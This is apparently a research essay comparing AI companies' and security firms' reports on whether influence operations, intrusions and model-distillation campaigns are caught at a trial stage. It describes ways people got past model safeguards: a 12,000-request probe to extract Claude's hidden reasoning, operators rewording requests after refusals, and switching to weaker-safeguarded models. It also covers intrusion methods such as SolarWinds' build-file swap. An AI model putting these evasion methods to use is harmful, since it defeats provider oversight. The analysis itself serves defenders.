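The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Anthropic says it acted before the network "could build an authentic audience", and most of the articles it found drew little visible engagement. The ban came late by any measure of what the operators had built or published. It was early only in terms of audience, which is often what "early" means in Meta's reports.

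The network also does not seem to have begun with a pilot, since the operators set up the whole group of sites in the same short period. In its first few weeks, the page about Congo was the most popular part of the operation, and most of the fake personas following the network had ties to that country, which could suggest a trial in one market. But only 318 of the articles, under 4%, were about Congo.

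### Other operations that Anthropic found

An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold access to a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. Its operators used Claude to build tools that sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty, and to run about 1,000 fake X accounts. The code made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before joining a campaign. Such an account looks harmless to a social network during that time, but anyone who reads the code can see its purpose.

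Anthropic found the Malaysian platform through its own detection systems. The operators registered the domain of their fake news site, *Malaysia Pulse*, on 10 May 2026, less than four months before the ban, but their fake accounts were already in use. Their dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, though Anthropic couldn't verify the figures. The company behind the platform was also seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. A vendor seeking a contract has a reason to run a small demonstration, but Anthropic doesn't describe one.

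Two of Anthropic's cases began with outside tips. In one, OpenAI noticed a Kenyan operator returning to its service and told Anthropic, which found the same kind of activity on Claude. The operator asked for tweets in batches of exactly 50, many praising the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise, and wanted them to read like spontaneous comments. The operator also used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. Without the tip, an investigator who saw one of these batches could easily have taken it for ordinary marketing.

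The other tip came from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate the Russian mercenary group Wagner. It led to the operator in the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station Wagner founded in 2017. The station was broadcasting the scripts daily. The operator also used Claude to write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to decide which staff to dismiss. Anthropic saw a new way of staffing an influence operation that was about eight years old.

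This pattern recurs in the report. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news into articles for established channels. People working for media of the Iranian opposition group MEK had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and imitate him, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts. Operators at three Iranian state institutions asked Claude for manuals and personas for campaigns that reached existing channels. A provider that detects the first use of AI in operations like these may still have missed the start of the operation.

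The Bangladeshi case comes closer to an operation built around a model. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program that requested content supporting the Awami League party in batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. The totals of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories imply about a hundred batches. The first few may have been a trial, but Anthropic doesn't describe them separately.

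The other surveillance operations had mostly moved well beyond testing. Two Iranian units fed their findings into a shared case-management system, and one of their organisations claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. Chinese users were producing daily briefings on dissidents and religious leaders. In Syria, an operator working in Chinese had Claude translate replies in real time while trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters. These operations were already targeting people, even when the operator was a single analyst with a few accounts. The Breakout Scale does not help determine whether such cases are small, because surveillance has no public audience.

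### A refused plan and a plan to test

According to OpenAI, the Chinese law enforcement user made the refused request in mid-October 2025. The request targeted Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included attacking her views of immigrants, complaining to politicians while posing as foreign residents, and accusing her of far-right sympathies. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on the campaign.

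The report named a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. Several accounts were created in late October, including a YouTube channel on October 27. So the refused request came about two weeks before the campaign appeared, which was enough time for a provider to warn the platforms. OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff noticed the request at the time, and the user's account was still open when they returned.

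The campaign attracted almost no audience. No meme on Pixiv got more than 108 views, and no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views by late November. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts within days. In November the operators changed the hashtag to one that sounded more natural in Japanese. They were learning from a poor start, as the operators in Benin and Croatia did, but the status report treats the first version as the campaign itself.

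OpenAI's next report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), gives the full account of the campaign against data centres. It contains better evidence of an intention to run trials than the description of the campaign as "testing narratives", which proved little by itself. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They uploaded a work report on Facebook that proposed combining ordinary posts with paid ads and "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences".

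Those are the operators' own plans, a kind of evidence missing from Meta's descriptions of 43 networks. But OpenAI doesn't report that the operators ran any such tests on Facebook, and the examples it published of the campaign's posts come from X. Advertisers also test repeatedly throughout a campaign, so the phrase doesn't show that the operators meant to start small and expand if the results were good.

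A second Chinese group in the report produced cartoons and comments about American tariffs and technology. Its posts appeared on X alongside posts from related accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed users' data. X suspended several of the linked accounts without prompting from OpenAI, having reached the same conclusion based only on behaviour on its own service.

### Institutions that the models didn't build

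OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an Israeli community of experts. Users in Russia were promoting the institute's website, which ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

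The site was registered in February 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI published its findings. The articles didn't come from OpenAI's models, so the company first saw the operation through its advertising. Others could have noticed sooner. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, though none of them had heard of it.

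OpenAI considers the case important because the operators had created "assets that could be scaled over time". The posts typically had few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. An institute with a website, an index and a modest following might be preparation for something larger. It might also be all the operators wanted, since other propagandists can use an official-looking source even if it isn't popular.

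Two later cases had gone much further by the time OpenAI acted. In one, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to write campaign material.

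The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The earliest one OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. During those 15 months, the operators used the model mainly to polish articles and pitches, which looks much the same as a real freelance journalist's use.

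### After the ban

A ban stops an operator from using one account. Whether it also stops the operation depends on how much the operator needs the model, and the companies seldom report what happened after a ban. The campaign against Takaichi started without ChatGPT. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban in the Mali case interrupted design work but not the platform itself, which ran locally and was built to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. In the Bangladeshi case, a script had scheduled YouTube videos well in advance, so some could have appeared after the accounts were banned. Anthropic expects that operator to try to return.

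Other operators have returned after being disrupted. OpenAI disrupted a Russian operation it calls "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described the operators using ChatGPT again to produce material about Africa and Britain, and using other companies' AI tools to make videos. The Kenyan operator also used both ChatGPT and Claude. That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a growing number of operators seemed to use several models.

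This makes tips between companies valuable. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI began investigating a Russian user after a lead from Meta. The user wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites under the name of Manuel Godsin, a scholar who doesn't seem to exist, and Meta removed the Facebook Pages that carried the user's posts. OpenAI had also given Meta leads on other networks. But a company can only send a tip about an operator it already knows about. In both the Kenyan and Godsin cases, the material was already circulating and the first company had begun investigating before it tipped off the second.

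A model can refuse a request before the provider bans the account, but the results are mixed. When Claude objected to parts of the Malaysian operation, the operators negotiated milder wording and continued building. A Chinese police user's request for a weekly surveillance report failed, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Repeated requests like these are a form of probing that only the provider can see. Anthropic doesn't say whether the refusals in these cases led anyone to examine the accounts.

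### Did providers act before launch?

The table below lists the influence operations in Anthropic's September report and in OpenAI's reports of February, June and August 2026, plus the S2T platform. It combines the two Chinese groups in the June report into one case. The stage shown is the latest that the operators are known to have reached by the time the company banned them.

| Case | Reported by | Stage when banned | First signal | Size | Breakout category |
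|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2T | Anthropic | Building, and profiling users | Not stated | 255+ synthetic accounts | Not rated |
| LKM | Anthropic | Publishing for months | Own investigation | About 70 sites, 320 X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysia | Anthropic | Fake accounts in use | Own detection systems | About 1,000 X accounts | 2 |
| Kenya | Anthropic | Posting | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
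| Central African Republic | Anthropic | Broadcasting daily | Tip from INPACT | One radio station, Telegram channels | 4 |
| Russian state media | Anthropic | Publishing | Own detection systems | Four Claude accounts | Not rated |
| Iranian institutions | Anthropic | Publishing | Own investigation | 100+ channels | 3 |
| Bangladesh | Anthropic | Publishing | Own investigation | 29 Claude accounts | 3 |
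| MEK | Anthropic | Publishing and holding conversations | Own investigation | At least four operators | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | Anthropic | Posting | Own investigation | About 300 social media accounts | 3 |
| Takaichi | OpenAI | Posting | Not stated | Almost 200 accounts removed, by the user's count | Not rated |
| Alleged cult leader | OpenAI | Publishing | Not stated | Six Facebook Pages posing as news outlets | 4 |
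| Godsin | OpenAI | Publishing | Lead from Meta | 53 articles | 4 |
| Rybar | OpenAI | Publishing | Not stated | 1.4 million subscribers to main channel | 3 |
| Chinese groups | OpenAI | Posting | Not stated | Not stated | 1 |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI | Publishing | AI-generated posts | One site, about a dozen Telegram channels | 3 |

In every case except S2T (15 of 16), the operators had published material before the company banned them. The public record therefore gives very little support to the claim that providers catch operations before launch, and the two cases from October 2026 would weaken the claim further.

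The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that providers catch operations before they find an audience. Five of the 13 rated cases are in Category 1 or 2, and several of those in higher categories had few readers. The articles about the alleged cult leader are in Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of them, although the operation's own Pages typically had a few hundred followers. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence of a wider audience. However, a small audience does not show that the provider kept it small. Most influence operations attract little attention whether or not anyone interrupts them, and in the Takaichi case the platforms seem to have removed most of the accounts.

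The sample probably underrepresents operations caught early. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and a ban on someone who had only sketched a campaign makes a poor case study. There is also no online activity to confirm what that person intended. Both companies may have stopped many operations at the planning stage without writing about them, but these reports don't give the number of bans at each stage.

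A provider that acts at that stage may learn little. In one borderline case that OpenAI did publish, users who were probably in China had ChatGPT draft emails from a consultancy called Nimbus Hub, offering paid work to American officials and policy analysts. The drafts resembled a foreign intelligence service's approach to possible recruits. OpenAI banned the accounts but couldn't determine whether anyone had sent the emails.

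## Intrusions reconstructed after the damage

Once investigators know what a large intrusion looked like, they can search older records for similar activity. Such searches uncovered the two best-documented trials before a large intrusion, neither of which anyone recognised at the time. The evidence for the MOVEit trial comes from old server logs, and the evidence for the SolarWinds trial comes from old releases of the American company's network software.

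### Tests on MOVEit servers

The MOVEit flaw that Clop exploited was an SQL injection, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2023). This type of flaw lets an attacker hide database commands in a request where the program expects ordinary data. Clop didn't need a password to exploit it. Kroll searched the web server logs of clients affected by the mass theft and found similar activity on four earlier occasions.

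The first visits came between 6 and 18 July 2021, when someone at a single internet address asked MOVEit servers for their customer numbers, or organisation IDs, apparently by hand. On 27 April 2022, similar commands arrived from another address for just under two hours. They reached two of Kroll's clients within 24 seconds, which suggests an automated tool. Kroll reports no further activity for over a year, until 15 and 16 May 2023, when the same commands ran for about 20 hours on a much larger scale. A shorter round followed on 22 May.

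The mass theft began on 27 May, the Saturday of a holiday weekend in the United States. This time the automated commands ended by installing a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a server through web requests. Clop used it to copy data. Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, alerted customers on 31 May. Early reports put the number of victims at 100 or more, and Clop claimed hundreds, according to SecurityWeek's *Evidence Suggests Ransomware Group Knew About MOVEit Zero-Day Since 2021*.

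An organisation ID has no resale value, which is one reason to read the early visits as tests. But an ID is more useful for choosing victims than for developing a method of attack, and Kroll thinks the IDs collected on 22 May would have helped Clop sort its victims and keep track of what it took from each. The two rounds in May 2023 therefore look more like the opening of the main operation than a trial of it. The visits in 2021 and 2022 fit the strict meaning of a pilot better, although Kroll doesn't say how many servers they reached. Kroll also looked only at organisations that Clop later robbed, so its analysis leaves out any that the group tested and then left alone.

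Clop may have spent some of the 13 months between the automated test and the theft waiting rather than testing. Kroll believes that the group already had a finished MOVEit exploit when it attacked users of GoAnywhere, another file-transfer program, in early 2023. Clop seems to have preferred to run one mass theft at a time.

A customer's own logs were unlikely to cause alarm, because the exploit worked through two legitimate components of the program and Kroll describes no stolen files or installed software from the early visits. Security products were very unlikely to have a rule for the flaw, because the program's maker didn't know about it.

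The attackers' internet addresses offered a better chance. Other investigators had linked the address used in July 2021 to Clop's attempts that month to exploit a third file-transfer program, Serv-U. The addresses used in April 2022 and mid-May 2023 were in the same block of 256 addresses as four that investigators listed as signs of the GoAnywhere attack. Once that list was public, a MOVEit customer could have searched its old logs for the whole block and found the visit from April 2022. It would have needed logs going back most of a year and a reason to look beyond the exact addresses on the list. The search would also have produced false alarms, because many unrelated people and companies can rent addresses in one block. Kroll doesn't report that anyone ran such a search.

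Clop's earlier campaigns were also a more general warning. CISA lists campaigns against Accellion's file-transfer product in 2020 and 2021 and against GoAnywhere in early 2023. By that spring, any maker of similar software could have guessed that it might be next. That guess could have justified a security review, but it wouldn't have revealed which flaw Clop would exploit or when.

### An empty class in SolarWinds' software

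SolarWinds makes Orion, software that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. In 2020, hackers whom American officials linked to the Russian government put a backdoor into Orion's updates, which customers then installed. The company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told NPR for *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that perhaps 18,000 customers had downloaded the code, but that far fewer were affected.

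The intruders had entered SolarWinds' development systems by 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted SolarWinds Earlier Than Previously Known* reports that Ramakrishna later moved the start of the intruders' reconnaissance back to January 2019. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes changes in the October 2019 release of Orion that seem designed to test whether they could insert code.

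ReversingLabs, a company that analyses software files, found a new, empty class (a named container for program code) in a file compiled on 10 October 2019. Its name, OrionImprovementBusinessLayer, blended in with the rest of the program. In a version of the same file compiled on 24 March 2020, that class held the backdoor. The reused name is strong evidence that the October change was a rehearsal for this attack. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* also describes the empty classes as a test, and says the finished backdoor was almost 4,000 lines long.

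This was an unusual pilot because SolarWinds sent the altered code to its customers in a normal update. The code did little, but it may have reached many systems. The intruders were mainly testing whether code that no SolarWinds developer had written could pass through the company's production process, receive its digital signature and arrive intact on customers' machines.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the intruders later inserted the real backdoor. Developers write source code, and a build server compiles it into the program that customers run. The intruders' tool, Sunspot, checked every second whether the server had started to build Orion. When a build started, Sunspot swapped one source file for an altered copy. It put the original back when the build ended, so anyone who opened the stored source code afterwards would have seen the clean version.

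The copy of Sunspot that CrowdStrike examined probably dates from 20 February 2020, when, according to SolarWinds, the intruders began inserting the backdoor. SolarWinds calls the February tool an "updated version", so the intruders presumably used an earlier one in October. If the earlier tool worked the same way, a review of the stored source code would have missed the empty class. Checking the digital signature would not have revealed the change either, because SolarWinds' own system signed the file afterwards.

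Comparing the finished program with its source code was the check most likely to catch the harmless change. David Wheeler's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (Linux Foundation, 2021) recommends verified reproducible builds, in which independent organisations compile the same source code and confirm that they get the same result. Rebuilding the October release on a clean machine would have revealed a class in the shipped file that was missing from the rebuilt one. This check doesn't depend on the added code doing anything harmful, so it is well suited to detecting a trial run.

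In practice it would have been difficult because, as Wheeler notes, almost no software can be rebuilt identically. Most developers never designed their build process for it. Two untampered builds of the same program may differ in many small ways, and an empty class could go unnoticed among them. The second machine also has to be out of the intruders' reach. A simpler check would compare the names of the classes in the finished file with those in the source code. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), the chief executive told the Senate that SolarWinds was adding checks that its compiled releases matched its source code, and moving to parallel build systems. Such a check was evidently feasible, but the company introduced it only after the attack.

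ReversingLabs instead proposed comparing what a program can do from one release to the next. It found six suspicious changes between the October file and a backdoored one from May 2020, including new abilities to inspect running programs and shut down the computer. This method would have missed the trial, because an empty class has no abilities, but it would have caught the backdoor. That would still have been useful, because the first backdoored file appeared more than eight months before SolarWinds learned of the attack.

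Several people noticed something odd in those months. In late May 2020, the US Justice Department saw unusual traffic from a server running an evaluation copy of Orion but didn't grasp its significance, according to *Wired* reporting quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. SolarWinds later identified two customer inquiries that may have been related. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause, and the second came in November. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, six months after the intruders had removed their code from its systems.

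All of those signs came from the working backdoor. If specialists examining a live backdoor on a customer's network couldn't explain what they saw, a customer was very unlikely to question an empty class in a signed update.

### Oracle's E-Business Suite

In 2025, somebody using Clop's name attacked users of Oracle E-Business Suite, a collection of business programs. On 29 September, the attackers began using hundreds, possibly thousands, of hijacked accounts to email executives, claiming to have stolen company data. John Hultquist of Google told CyberScoop that the campaign had probably affected dozens of organisations. *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of a zero-day flaw to 9 August. CrowdStrike also dates the first known exploitation to that day, but can't rule out that more than one group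 used the flaw.

The possible trial came a month before the August attacks. On 10 July 2025, a server that later took part in those attacks sent suspicious web requests to an Oracle system. Internet scans showed that, around that time, the server was running a type of program consistent with an exploit leaked in October. But Ukhanov and colleagues found no sign that the Oracle system had fetched anything from the attackers or run their commands, and they call an early attempt only "plausible".

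Oracle released its regular security updates later in July. After that, requests came from a second server, and some of them timed out, perhaps because an exploit had failed. Ukhanov and colleagues can't say whether the same people sent both sets of requests. The attackers went through a different component in August. They may have tried one method in July, found it unreliable or blocked by the update, and switched to another. That would be a textbook use of a pilot, but the evidence doesn't rule out two unrelated groups.

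The investigators couldn't classify the July traffic, even though they had the leaked exploit and known break-ins to compare it with. An Oracle customer looking at the same log lines in July would have had neither. If the traffic was a trial, it came 30 days before the first known break-ins, and a defender had only those 30 days to prevent the theft. CyberScoop's figure of almost three months counts the time until the extortion emails, which arrived after the attackers had held some of the data for weeks.

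### Ransomware in poorer countries

The security company Performanta claims more broadly that ransomware groups try their tools in developing countries before using them in richer ones. These groups encrypt victims' files and demand payment. Performanta's main example is Medusa, ransomware whose developers let other criminals, known as affiliates, use it in attacks. According to TechRadar's *Developing countries are being used by hackers to try out new ransomware*, Medusa first appeared in South Africa, Senegal and Tonga and then hit organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and France.

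Attackers would have reasons to test campaigns in Africa. Gal Nakash of the security company Reco said in *Criminals Are Testing Their Ransomware Campaigns in Africa* (Adebayo, 2024) that a realistic test environment is hard to build. Poorly protected organisations can serve as a substitute and are less likely to notice an attack. Performanta's chief executive, Guy Golan, argued in *Research suggests Africa is a test bed for nation state cyber warfare* (SecurityWorldMarket, 2024) that attackers probably also see less risk in Africa than in the West.

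Even so, the order in which countries appear is poor evidence of testing. In TechRadar, Sherrod DeGrippo of Microsoft gave a simpler explanation, that ransomware is now cheap enough for criminals in developing countries to launch their own small attacks. Hanah-Marie Darley of the security company Darktrace thinks Medusa cut its prices, which led to more attacks in poorer countries. In either case, different attackers who happened to use the same product may have hit the early and later victims.

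The evidence on Medusa fits this explanation at least as well. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory written with the FBI and updated in August 2026, dates the ransomware to June 2021 and its use of affiliates to early 2023 or earlier. It describes Medusa's users as opportunists who look for unpatched software rather than particular organisations or sectors. A country with many unpatched servers could therefore see attacks early even if nobody chose it for a test.

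This also weakens a warning sign suggested in Adebayo's article, because opportunists normally hit a wide range of victims. Funsho Richard, a security consultant, says in the article that a test campaign might hit a wider range of businesses than ordinary ransomware, which favours industries such as finance and energy. Adebayo also cites Performanta's finding that banking trojans (malware that steals from bank accounts) rose by 59% in Kenya and 32% in Nigeria in a single quarter. These are used for a different kind of crime, and a rise in one place doesn't show that the same attackers later went elsewhere.

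Cisco Talos' *Threat actor believed to be spreading new MedusaLocker variant since 2022* describes movement in the opposite direction. An attacker using MedusaLocker, which is unrelated to Medusa despite the similar name, hit mostly European victims in late 2022 and early 2023 and then turned towards Latin America. Neither this case nor Medusa's list of countries is enough to show whether Performanta is right. Testing its claim would require the dates of each affiliate's attacks, to see whether the same people moved from poorer countries to richer ones.

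The best evidence for the claim concerns an exploit for a newly discovered flaw. Nadir Izrael of the security company Armis said his company saw attackers discussing the exploit, and that they "specifically targeted a few" exposed servers in poorer countries to see how reliable it was. A few weeks later, Armis's decoy servers recorded the attackers going after companies in Southeast Asia. If Izrael's account is right, the attackers' own words show that this was a pilot in the strict sense, and a defender saw it at the time. But TechRadar doesn't name the flaw or the attackers, or report whether a larger campaign followed.

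### Large attacks with no known trial

According to the advisory, Medusa's users exploit flaws within 24 hours of their announcement. They did this with a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that became public in February 2026. Medusa had affected more than 500 victims by April 2026, but the advisory doesn't specify how many were attacked through newly announced flaws.

CISA and the FBI see no sign that Medusa's users develop exploits. The users take published ones or get them from unknown sources before the flaw becomes public, sometimes up to a week ahead. Whoever wrote an exploit may well have tested it, perhaps on real servers, but as part of someone else's operation. A defender who looked only for earlier activity by Medusa's users would not find that test.

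Medusa's users check each break-in as they go. After exploiting a server, they make it contact Interactsh, a public tool that records incoming requests, at a web address that includes the victim's name. They then read the record to see which attacks worked. Defenders can look for this contact in their outgoing traffic, which may let them act before the encryption starts. However, the warning comes after the break-in and concerns only that victim. The check gives the attacker information similar to what Clop got by collecting organisation IDs, but it happens when the attack is already under way.

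Ukhanov and colleagues list four earlier mass thefts associated with the Clop name, from users of Accellion, GoAnywhere, MOVEit and Cleo software. They describe the usual sequence as mass exploitation of a zero-day, then theft, then extortion several weeks later. They mention no trial before any of the four, although Kroll found one before the MOVEit theft. A short account that doesn't mention a trial is therefore very weak evidence that none took place.

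Kroll's discovery depended on clients that still had web server logs from almost two years before the theft. An investigator whose client deletes logs after three months could not find a trial like the one in July 2021. Incident responders also have more urgent work than reading old logs, such as removing the intruder and working out what was stolen. When no trial is known, the attackers may have gone straight to full scale, the evidence may have been lost, or nobody may have looked for it.

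The lead times below run from the trial to the first known use of the method in the larger operation. For SolarWinds, the endpoint is the first known backdoored file. Counting from the intruders' first reconnaissance in January 2019 would give a lead time of about 14 months instead of five and a half.

| Case | Trial or possible trial | Larger operation | Lead time | Seen then or only afterwards |
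|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit, manual commands | 6–18 July 2021 | 27 May 2023 | About 22 months | Only afterwards |
| MOVEit, automated commands | 27 April 2022 | 27 May 2023 | 13 months | Only afterwards |
| SolarWinds | 10 October 2019 | 24 March 2020 | About five and a half months | Only afterwards |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 10 July 2025, unconfirmed | 9 August 2025 | 30 days, if it was a trial | Only afterwards |
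| Exploit discussed by attackers, according to Armis | Date not given | None reported | Unknown | Then |
| Medusa's use of newly announced flaws | None known | Within 24 hours of the announcement | None | No known trial to see |
| Accellion, GoAnywhere and Cleo | None mentioned by Ukhanov and colleagues | 2020–21, early 2023 and late 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |

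## AI companies' reports on intrusions and the copying of models

Clop's tests on MOVEit servers left a few lines in each of several organisations' logs, and nobody compared those logs until after the theft. When attackers test an AI model, the company that runs it has the whole record. In the clearest trial described in the AI companies' reports, an AI laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to learn which ones would make the model reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed. According to Anthropic, the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

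### A test of 12,000 requests

The laboratory was collecting material for distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This takes fewer resources than developing the same abilities from scratch, and many developers do it legitimately. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when an outside company does it covertly and on an industrial scale, usually through networks of fake accounts.

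Claude reasons through hard problems in writing before it answers. A model trained on this written reasoning can pick up some of Claude's general ability to reason, which helps with almost any task. Customers therefore see only a summary of the reasoning, and the laboratory was looking for ways to get the original.

This test of what a model would refuse was a pilot in the strict sense. Such tests normally count as probing, but each successful request here also gave the laboratory some of the reasoning it wanted, from the company whose models it later copied at scale. The evidence of the test's purpose is also unusually good, because the successful techniques reappeared in the larger campaign.

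The test was tiny compared with the distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't name the laboratory that ran the test, so the last column below is only for a sense of scale.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | 12,000 requests as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 0.008% |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 0.05% |
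| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 0.1% |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 0.4% |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 3% |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It would have got through 12,000 requests in about six minutes.

A provider is therefore unlikely to notice such a test from its volume. The content of the requests is more likely to reveal it, since few ordinary customers ask for a model's hidden reasoning in thousands of different ways. Anthropic has built classifiers, which sort requests automatically, to recognise extraction attempts. It can also see which requests succeeded and block those methods first. Some alarms will be false, because AI safety researchers also try many ways around models' safeguards.

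Anthropic gives no dates for the test or the campaign and doesn't say when it noticed either. The laboratory went on to use the techniques that had worked in the test, so Anthropic evidently hadn't blocked them all in time. The case shows that a provider can have all the evidence of a pilot in its own records and still fail to prevent the larger operation.

Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Strong safeguards can thus end a trial even if nobody recognises it as one, although in this case they also drove the operators to other models.

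### Attacks that Google found in preparation

The best case for early detection comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Several prominent criminals were planning to attack many systems at once with a zero-day in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and believes that finding it early "may have prevented its use".

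This was the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Google based that judgement on the script's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score. It doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so another provider might have seen the exploit being developed, unless the criminals ran a model themselves.

Google doesn't describe any use of the exploit on a real system, so it interrupted the operation at the preparation stage. The exploit required a valid password, which would have limited the planned attack. Still, the criminals had a working exploit and planned to use it widely, and the tool's maker learned of the flaw before the planned attack. By contrast, MOVEit's maker alerted its customers only after the mass theft had begun.

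Google says Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws, helped find a flaw that attackers were about to use, and that Google stopped them first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes another case. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would automate network scanning and other first steps of a break-in. The group never finished the system, and Google shut down the assets behind the project.

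These cases suggest that defenders are sometimes better at detecting preparation than trials. Building an exploit with AI can take many requests, which gives the provider more activity to notice. Google saw a group that it calls APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. But Google doesn't say how many similar efforts it missed, so we can't tell from three successes how often early detection works.

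### What 832 banned accounts can show

The study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues seems to provide the missing figures. It found that 69% of the accounts had used a model to develop capabilities, and only 6.5% had used one to move through a victim's network. A reader might conclude that Anthropic stopped most of these attackers while they were still developing capabilities.

The percentages don't support that conclusion, because they describe the help attackers wanted, which may differ from how far the attackers had got. An intruder who had already robbed ten companies and came to Claude only for new malware would count as developing capabilities. The categories also overlap. The median account used a model for 16 techniques, and 56% of accounts used one for collecting data from computers. Guru and colleagues don't give the dates of each account's first request, first attack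 and ban, which an outsider would need to work out how many bans came before an attack.

The study covers only accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators found, so it misses attackers who avoided both. It also leaves out bans with too little detail to classify. These probably include most bans made after only two or three requests, so the study may lack the earliest detections.

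Guru and colleagues also checked whether attackers who used more techniques had higher risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation was only 0.27, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques therefore accounts for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in the scores.

In 2025, the espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world and succeeded in a few cases. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reports that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors used at least as many, and several low-risk actors used more.

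GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software that let Claude run hacking tools, look at the results and choose the next step. A provider that ranked accounts by the number of techniques they used would have put the group among many less dangerous ones. The same would happen with a capable group's pilot, which might involve a few familiar techniques on a few targets.

Moving through a victim's network was a better sign of high risk. The 54 accounts that used AI to do this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of the difference may come from the scoring method, because the score includes the model's contribution and the impact. This sign also appears late, when the attacker is already inside the network. Anthropic is developing ways to detect long chains of actions that an AI carries out by itself. These methods could in principle reveal a trial before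 it reaches a victim.

### Testing out of victims' sight

An attacker who owns a copy of a product can test an exploit on it without touching anyone else's system. The group Anthropic calls GTG-10007 did this routinely. Its Chinese-speaking members, at least two of them undergraduates, had Claude search the software of network and security equipment for flaws. Claude wrote exploits, tested them on laboratory copies and revised them until they worked. One such automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

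The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations. Those organisations couldn't have seen the earlier laboratory tests, so an actual attack would have been their first warning. But Anthropic had a record of the tests because Claude did them. In cases like this, the AI provider has evidence of the testing that the victim doesn't.

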